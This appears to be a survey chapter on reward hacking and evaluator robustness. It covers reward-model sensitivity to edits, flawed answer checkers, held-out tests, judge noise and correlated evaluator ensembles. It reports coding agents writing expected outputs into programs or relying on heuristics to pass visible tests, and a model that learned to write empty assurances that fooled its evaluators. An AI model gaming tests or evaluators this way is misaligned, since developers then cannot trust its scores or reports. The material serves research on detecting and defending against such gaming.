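Researchers can check whether a reward model's preferences stay the same after irrelevant edits, even though the model can't run an answer the way a checker runs a program. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started from an existing benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model ranks an item correctly if it gives the better response the higher score. The researchers applied 28 kinds of edits, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code.

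Few edits preserve quality exactly. Wrapping a response in ten quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could reasonably like it less. Wu and colleagues therefore usually made the same edit to both responses and checked only whether the ranking changed.

One of the largest effects came from an accidental formatting difference in the original benchmark. Every correct mathematics response put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics cut ranking accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the apparent skill at recognizing correct mathematics was a preference for boxed answers. Other edits were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one. In many cases accuracy fell below the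 50% expected from guessing. Seven of the ten systems were conventional reward models that output a score, and the one that ranked highest on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

#### Penalizing different scores for the same meaning

To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each response $y$ in the training data as $\tilde y$ and trained the reward model to minimize

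$$\bigl(RM(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2$$

averaged over the data. Here $s$ is the human rating, and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls how much consistency counts.

Suppose people rated a response 0.9, and the reward model scores the original 0.9 but the paraphrase 0.5. The loss is $0+10\times0.16=1.6$. If the model scored both versions 0.7, the loss would be only 0.04. Training therefore favors consistency even when it adds a small error on the original, and the results reflect this.

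| Type of prompt | Original items, standard → penalized | Edited items, standard → penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Accuracy fell on the original items in every category and rose on the edited items in three of the four. On the safety prompts, the penalized model lost less accuracy after editing only because it started lower, and it ranked fewer items correctly both before and after editing. More encouragingly, the model became more robust to quite different edits, such as added text that it should ignore, even though the only edits used in training were paraphrases.

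The penalty also improved selection. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses and, separately, to choose responses for fine-tuning. Outputs obtained with the penalized model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. The language model that judged these comparisons had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would have provided a better test.

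The penalty works only on errors that differ between the original and the paraphrase. A paraphrase of a long answer is still long, so a reward model that overrates long answers gives both versions the same inflated score, and the penalty is zero. Flattery would also go unpenalized if the paraphrase kept the compliments.

### Stress tests for answer checkers

A developer can stress-test a scorer before using it by editing answers in two ways. Some edits preserve correctness, so if the score changes, the scorer is sensitive to something irrelevant. Others make a correct answer wrong, so if the score doesn't fall, the scorer fails to measure something essential.

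In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) edited mathematical answers and reran four programs that check them. Xin started from 4,990 correct answers and applied 43 edits whose effect on correctness is known in advance, so nobody had to grade the results. For example, adding a period to the end of a correct answer can't make it wrong.

Changing how a correct answer was written often made the checker reject it. The most lenient checker accepted 95.2% of the correct variants. The strictest, a nondefault configuration of the widely used library math-verify, accepted 53.8%. The library's default configuration accepted 79.9%, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its mistaken rejections.

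These rejections matter for any defense that changes the test and accepts only answers that pass again. The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the correct variants, so a developer who required both to accept an answer would reject at least that share of them. The loss in practice could be much smaller, because real model outputs contain such variants in different proportions. Still, a failed recheck does not prove that an answer is an exploit.

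*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) studied wrong answers that checkers accept. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, small programs and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software), then generated wrong answers and compared each faulty checker with a stricter version. The faulty arithmetic checker took the first number anywhere in a response as the answer, and it accepted 83% of the wrong responses. The faulty code checker accepted 56% of the wrong programs, including some that only printed the text the checker searched for.

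Fixing the code checker one step at a time reduced the number of wrong programs it accepted. The faulty version accepted 55 of 100. Not counting printed text lowered this to 26, and then adding hidden tests lowered it to zero. The strict arithmetic and tool-call checkers also accepted no wrong answers. These zeros are unsurprising because Ray designed the strict checkers against the same list of bugs that the wrong answers exploited. Ray also warns that the zeros apply only to the generated cases.

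### Held-out tests

A developer can resample the test by running the same program on hidden tests, whose inputs the model never saw. A small number of hidden tests can easily miss a flaw, however. For example, a shortcut that works on 95% of inputs passes ten randomly drawn hidden tests about 60% of the time.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried this on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gave the rest to the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The agents ran on models from 2025 and could read and edit the test files. People then reviewed the suspicious solutions.

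Of the 462 solutions, 14 passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected outputs written into them. Three were heuristics, programs that handle many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. One common kind of heuristic computes the answer for small inputs and returns a fixed value for large ones. The remaining four were honest attempts that each failed only one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case.

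The held-out tests also missed some shortcuts. On the 145 problems with sound tests, six of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of test inputs in the original benchmark. The held-out tests were a random part of the same collection, so they couldn't catch a heuristic if no test in the collection contained the kind of input that breaks it. On these problems, no solution with hardcoded answers passed the held-out tests.

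A language model that read the code did better here than the held-out tests, so Gabor and colleagues relied on it instead of the tests for newer models.

#### Testing features in combination

Held-out tests can catch more if they are designed to differ from the visible ones. For a database program, Zhao and colleagues used visible tests that checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. The held-out tests used queries that needed several of these operations at once. The written specification already required such combinations, so the held-out tests added no new requirements.

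Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two pass rates in each run. The largest difference was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably shrink the difference.

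Zhao and colleagues treat any positive difference as reward hacking, which is too broad because combining features is also harder for a programmer making an honest attempt. They found larger differences for weaker models, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor checks for more specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests. The four honest attempts among the 14 solutions in Gabor and colleagues' study support that caution. The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants working software, since the program is wrong either way.

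### What has to stay and what has to break

An altered test exposes an exploit if the change keeps what makes an answer right but breaks what the exploit relies on. Renaming the trains does both when the exploit is a list of their names. Adding a period to a correct answer fails the first condition if the checker can't handle periods, because the altered test then rejects correct answers.

Rewording answers and checking them again clearly failed to expose the exploits in Ray's experiments. Ray rewrote the wrong answers so that they looked different but still exploited the same bugs. Before the rewriting, the faulty checker accepted and the strict one rejected 50% of all the arithmetic cases, 87% of the tool calls and 56% of the programs. Afterward, the figures were 51%, 89% and 53%. They barely changed because none of the exploits depended on appearance.

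The designer of a check therefore has to guess what an exploit might rely on, and one of the checkers in Xin's audit shows how easy it is to guess wrong. To allow for rounding, which is sensible, it accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference answer. It therefore rejects 501 when the right answer is 500 but accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000, even if the problem asks for an exact whole number. When Xin tried answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 of the others. A designer who varied the spacing, notation and wording of the problem but used only small numbers would have found no wrong answers accepted, even though a policy trained against this checker would earn full reward for answering 10,001 instead of 10,000.

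## Repeated scoring and disagreement among evaluators

The checker in Xin's audit accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 every time the developer runs it. A judge model is usually less predictable, and may rate the same output 9 on one run and 7 on the next. The developer can therefore resample the score by rerunning one evaluator or using several, although neither method helps against an exploit that works on every evaluator.

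### The highest of many noisy scores

As before, write the score of an output as $q+b+\varepsilon$, the deserved score plus repeated error plus noise. Suppose each part varies across outputs like an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer who scores $K$ outputs once and picks the highest can expect a winning score of

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

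where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 outputs, $\kappa_K$ is 1.77, so the winning score averages 3.06. The three parts contribute in proportion to their variances, which makes 1.02 of this quality, 1.02 repeated error and 1.02 noise. The winner really is better than average, but its score overstates its quality by 2.04.

Scoring the winner again replaces the noise that raised its original score with new noise that averages zero. The expected score drops to 2.04. Averaging more fresh scores makes the estimate more precise but doesn't lower the expected score, because the remaining overstatement of 1.02 is repeated error, which recurs each time the output is scored. The developer has to leave out the original score, because averaging it with one fresh score would keep half of the inflation from noise.

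Rescoring only the winner corrects its score but doesn't change which output is chosen. The developer can instead score every output several times and choose the one with the highest average. With four scores per output, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.02 to 1.18, but its expected repeated error rises by the same amount. Averaging reduces noise, so the search gets better at finding both good outputs and exploits.

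Scores can be inflated even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a program worse by one point, and the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation of one point. A developer who accepts only apparent improvements will accept this change 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates that the noise averages 1.53 points when the change is accepted, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

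Hu and Tang measured score inflation in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. The final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

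The noise in these loops came mostly from the choice of items. Scoring an instruction again on the same 16 items would largely repeat the error, while scoring it on new items would give a different error. Whether an error counts as noise therefore depends on what the developer resamples.

### How much of a judge's error is noise

Judge models can be very noisy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses 50 times each and estimated that noise made up 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's. The paper attributes the variance between questions to genuine differences in quality, but that variance also includes errors a judge repeats across runs, because those errors differ between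 questions.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, which separated out some of the errors that repeat across runs. Run-to-run noise accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 16.7%, and another 14.3% came from particular judges rating particular essays unusually high or low. As in Kishore's simulation, averaging more runs would reduce only the run-to-run noise.

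Setting the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the noise, depending on the judge, but changed average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000. A judge can therefore become almost perfectly self-consistent without becoming more accurate.

The strictest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Such differences matter when a score has to clear a fixed pass mark, but much less when a developer picks the best of several outputs for one prompt, since a strict judge takes roughly the same amount off each. The wording of the instructions can also change how strict a judge is. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges from several model families rated the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions. The instructions determined whether the judges overrated or underrated the best-of-16 winners relative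 to unit tests.

Best-of-N needs a judge that ranks responses correctly within each prompt, but a judge can rank them poorly and still do well on the usual measure, overall correlation with reference ratings. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, partly because coarse scoring left 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%.

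### What averaging several evaluators removes

Now let $J$ evaluators rate each output on a common scale. Suppose each one's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their mean error $\bar e$ is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\,r\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right)$$

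Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start their analysis from this formula. The first term vanishes as evaluators are added, but the second approaches $r\sigma^2$. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance gives the number of independent evaluators that would do equally well, $J_{\text{eff}}=J/(1+(J-1)\,r)$, which is the formula Nitarach applied to votes. When $r$ is positive, $J_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/r$, so if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, no number of evaluators does better than 2.5 independent ones.

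The formula also applies when one judge scores repeatedly. The scores then share the error that the judge repeats in every run, and $r$ is that error's share of the error variance. If we leave out strictness, Sunkavalli's figures of 14.3% and 7.8% give $r=0.65$, so any number of runs by such a judge is equivalent to at most about 1.5 scores from independent judges.

### Disagreement measures only the errors that differ

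If two evaluators both overrate an output by 3 points, they agree perfectly, but their average is 3 points too high. If one instead underrates it by 3, their scores are 6 points apart and their average is exactly right. Disagreement measures the differences between the evaluators' errors, while the accuracy of the average depends on the mean of those errors.

Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. Once differences in strictness have been removed, its expected value is

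$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r)$$

The disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to $\sigma^2$. Averaging therefore removes the part of each evaluator's error variance that appears as disagreement and leaves the rest. With five evaluators, $r=0.4$ and $\sigma=1$, it removes 0.48 and leaves 0.52. For evaluators of a given individual accuracy, less disagreement overall means a less accurate average.

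Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every evaluator shares. Suppose every evaluator gives three outputs the scores 8, 5 and 5. The outputs may deserve these scores, or they may deserve 4, 7 and 7, with every evaluator overrating the first by 4 and underrating the others by 2. In the second case the top-scoring output is the worst of the three, but the scores are the same in both cases, and so are all the averages, correlations and measures of disagreement computed from them.

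Afrin and Shihab's general proof works the same way. For any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the outputs, adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves every score unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

### Searching against an ensemble

Best-of-N looks for outputs that the ensemble overrates. If the mean error has variance $v$ and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

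$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where the logarithm is natural. The proof uses the fact that the largest of $K$ numbers is never greater than the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For errors $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and any $\lambda>0$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$. The table applies the bound to a search over 1,000 outputs with $\sigma=1$. Its last column gives the exact expected overstatement if errors are normal and true quality is also normal with a standard deviation of 1.

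| Evaluators | Effective number | Upper bound | Exact value in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.72 | 2.29 |
| Five, correlation 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.68 | 1.37 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.35 | 1.10 |
| Five, independent | 5 | 1.66 | 0.59 |

Five independent evaluators do much better than infinitely many correlated ones. By this bound, searching 1,000 outputs with infinitely many correlated evaluators is only as safe as searching $K^r$ outputs, about 16 here, with a single evaluator.

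The condition on large errors matters because a rare exploit breaks it. Suppose the ensemble's average is exactly right except on one exploit that has probability 0.001 and scores 10 points too high. The variance of the error is 0.1, so the formula gives a bound of 1.2. But best-of-1,000 sampling draws the exploit 63% of the time, and if it is selected whenever it appears, the expected overstatement is 6.3. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that variance alone doesn't establish their bound.

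### Mean, minimum, penalty or abstention

The developer still has to turn several scores into one decision. The simplest way is to take the mean. Taking the minimum means that an output scores well only if every evaluator rates it highly. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean, such as a multiple of the variance of the scores. The developer can also abstain, accepting no output when the evaluators disagree too much. The hypothetical outputs below show how these rules differ.

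| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | 5.5 from all | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Exploit that fools one evaluator | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Good answer that one evaluator underrates | 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.8 | 3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Exploit that fools every evaluator | 9 from all | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

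The mean ranks the exploit that fools one evaluator above the honest answer. The minimum and the penalty both reverse this order, but they also reject the good answer because of one low score. A developer who abstains whenever the variance exceeds 2 would likewise discard both that exploit and the good answer. The exploit that fools every evaluator ranks first under every rule, and its variance is too low to trigger abstention.

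Every method of combining scores except the mean also requires the evaluators to use the same scale. Otherwise the minimum is mostly the strictest evaluator's score, and the variance mostly measures differences in strictness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem with reward models trained on pairs of responses. This training determines only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so all of a model's scores for that prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues added a term to the training that pulls the scores toward zero.

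Early results favored the cautious rules. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed for fine-tuning. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and stood in for true quality. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

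Quality never declined as the search grew with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when some labels were wrong. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were flipped. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent it.

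Eisenstein and colleagues got a different ranking in their best-of-N tests, where the mean was usually the best rule or close to it and the minimum was generally worse. They drew at most 64 responses per prompt, so they were far less likely to find a response that just one evaluator scored too high. That may explain the difference, though the two sets of experiments also used different data and models.

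Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing answers to 120 grade-school math problems with known solutions. A very weak generator produced 32 answers per problem, including at least one correct answer for 44 of the problems. The mean of five reward models selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a weighting based on the errors' covariance each selected correctly for 13, a method designed to model shared errors for 11, and the best single reward model for 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules, but the single model's scores overestimated the quality of the selected answers significantly more than the mean did.

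### How independent real evaluators are

No rule for combining scores reliably beats the mean, so the correlation between evaluators matters more than the choice of rule. To test one way of lowering that correlation, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

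Reward models disagreed about responses selected by best-of-N. Models from a different pretraining run scored the winning response much lower than the model that had chosen it. Models from the same pretraining run also scored it lower, but by less. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many errors, including those in the ensembles that Coste and colleagues built.

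Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better as a result. On one summarization task, a larger reward model scored their best-of-N choices higher than ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. The gain is modest, and pretraining five models is expensive.

A panel of models from different developers can add little independent judgment, though it seems an easier way to get variety. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, a panel of four reward models from three families was worth only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Compared with a single model, the panel reduced the amount by which the winning response's score overstated its quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80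 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Some of that gap would have remained even with perfect evaluators, because a reward model outside the panel defined quality, and the response it rated best ranked first partly because it was overrated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a larger panel with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth

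$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

independent votes, and a panel of any size with this correlation would be worth at most 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel only 77.7%.

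Using judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.44 for two OpenAI models and the same for two Meta models. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed how many independent votes the panel was worth, and having the judges reason before answering lowered the number to 1.94. Ambiguous items could explain some of the correlation, since the majority view may not be the only reasonable one. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

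In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). On the other items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but abstaining whenever the judges disagreed would have given up 68% of the items and still accepted 29 unanimous errors. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, so the 319 would most likely have included no errors.

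These items came from a fixed dataset, and nobody had searched for cases that would fool the judges. A search for high scores would favor outputs that all the judges overrate, so unanimous verdicts would probably be wrong more often.

### Exploits that every evaluator rewards

Optimization produced such outputs in Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

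Every member of the ensembles rewarded these changes, including members with different pretraining seeds. In the human data, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move the policy so far from the reward models' training examples that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores agree even though none was trained on relevant examples.

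Judge models can fail in the same way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school math without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

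They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found new formulas that most of the evaluators accepted. This was one experiment with small models, and a stronger group of evaluators might have delayed the collapse.

A theorem explains why a bigger crowd would not necessarily help. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models drawn independently from one training process. Optimizing a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on KL divergence ideally produces the policy

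$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

As the ensemble grows, optimizing a policy against its mean reward gives a true quality closer to that reached by optimizing against the average of all reward models the training process could produce. With $n$ models, the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit if that average equals true quality, but if the average is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more exactly.

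For example, suppose the reward models that a training process produces overrate an exploit by 1 on average, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Optimization then multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to an equally good, correctly rated output by $e^{4}$, or about 55, no matter how many of these reward models the developer averages.

The rate of $1/\sqrt n$ can also be misleading under strong optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the constant in front of it could be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $M$ is the maximum size of a score. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, that is nearly 5 billion. This is a worst case, but the theorem therefore guarantees little for any ensemble of practical size.

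### What an outside anchor adds

An anchor is a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as a known answer, an exact check or a human rating. It can show which of the two explanations of the scores 8, 5 and 5 is right, because it tests whether the first output deserves its 8.

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse with known answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they gave it 1%. The model being trained had no information about which problems these were, so it could not limit its empty assurances to the others.

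The reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of "Yes", which may explain why anchoring 1% of the problems was nearly enough. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator can detect that an answer is wrong and lowers the probability to 0.0001, the reward drops by about 9. A penalty of 9 on one problem in 100 roughly cancels a gain of 0.1 on each of the other 99. A reward with a smaller maximum penalty might need more anchored problems.

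Anchors can also correct an evaluator's scale, but this does little for selection. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's strictness and subtract it. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking, so an exploit that ranked first still ranks first.

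If a developer uses one stronger but imperfect judge as an anchor for measuring every evaluator, the judge's mistakes look like a mistake that all the evaluators share. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, but its variance appeared to be 1.626 when measured against an anchor whose own error had variance 1. The anchor's error did not affect disagreement among the evaluators, so a developer could not have detected the problem from that disagreement.

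Two anchors can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each anchor, multiplies the two results for each output, and averages the products. The anchors' own errors then cancel out on average. In the simulation, this gave 0.623. The condition is hard to meet with real models, though. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as anchors had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no exact check.

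A judge can also make its own reference by solving the task before grading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, this helped Qwen3 judges that could solve the tasks choose among programs, but it hurt the smallest judge, which could not solve them. A judge's own reference may also contain the same misunderstanding that would have led the judge to accept a wrong program.

An exact check is free of this problem as long as it doesn't have bugs like those in the checkers that Ray studied. If running it on every candidate is practical, it can replace the ensemble as the scorer. Otherwise, the developer should use it on outputs that won the search. In the normal example above, a random output has an average error of zero, while the winner of a search over 1,000 outputs with one evaluator is overrated by 2.29, so checking random outputs would miss the problem. Checking 100 winners and finding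 no exploits is good evidence that exploits make up less than about 3% of winners on similar prompts, because at a rate of 3% all 100 would pass only about 5% of the time.

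## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Often no exact check exists, and the developer has only the model's own answers to go by. Majority voting, frequency screens and semantic entropy all favor answers that recur, so if a model makes the same mistake every time, they favor the mistake. Researchers have measured how often this happens on benchmark questions. They counted errors of fact and reasoning rather than exploits, because the models had no scorer to exploit. But a resampling check measures only repetition, so it can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated exploit.

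### Errors that look like certainty

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. The model answers a question once at temperature zero and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, by the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy, and that answer is wrong. They call every other error inconsistent.

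The number of errors that every sample repeats depends on the temperature. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06. The chance that all 15 samples contain the first token then rises from 3.5% to 40%. An error that counts as self-consistent at temperature 0.5 could therefore produce disagreement between samples at temperature 1.

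Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions with short answers. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling could therefore flag a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes. These models date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

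To find out which methods can detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models, one in which all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and one in which they were all self-consistent. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four models and both kinds of question. Guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the method tends to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones.

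| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy falls from close to the best method to the worst, but the definition of a self-consistent error nearly guarantees this. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, so no correct answer can look more certain. If a share $c$ of the correct answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the errors. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $c/2$, which is never above 0.5. The individual measurements ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The other rows are more informative, since nothing in the definition forces those methods to fail. The model's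 token probabilities were nearly useless on these errors, and its rating of its own answer was only somewhat better. The classifiers, which were trained on one kind of question and tested on the other, did best, but they need labeled examples and access to the model's internals.

### How often a consistent answer is wrong

AUROC doesn't measure how far a developer can trust an answer that most samples share. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, estimated this from 265,000 samples. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew them from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question they were assigned from GPQA Diamond and the AIME. Ding compared the agreement rate with whether the most common answer was correct. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where zero would mean no relationship.

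The correlation between agreement and correctness was weakest for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. High agreement multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 1.2. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a chain-of-thought prompt, the factor was about 1.9, as the error rate dropped from 42% overall to 28% at high agreement.

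These data have weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer, which would make a consistently right model look consistently wrong. Ding reran 48 of the questions on recorded model versions, with 20 samples each, and the larger model was again more consistent but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on only 63%.

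GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is not a reasoning model. Ding also tried three newer Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each and no control over the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions. Of those answers, 36% were wrong, compared with 42% of its most common answers overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate, and its error rate fell from 37% overall to 20% when agreement was high. Each of these percentages is based on a few dozen answers at most.

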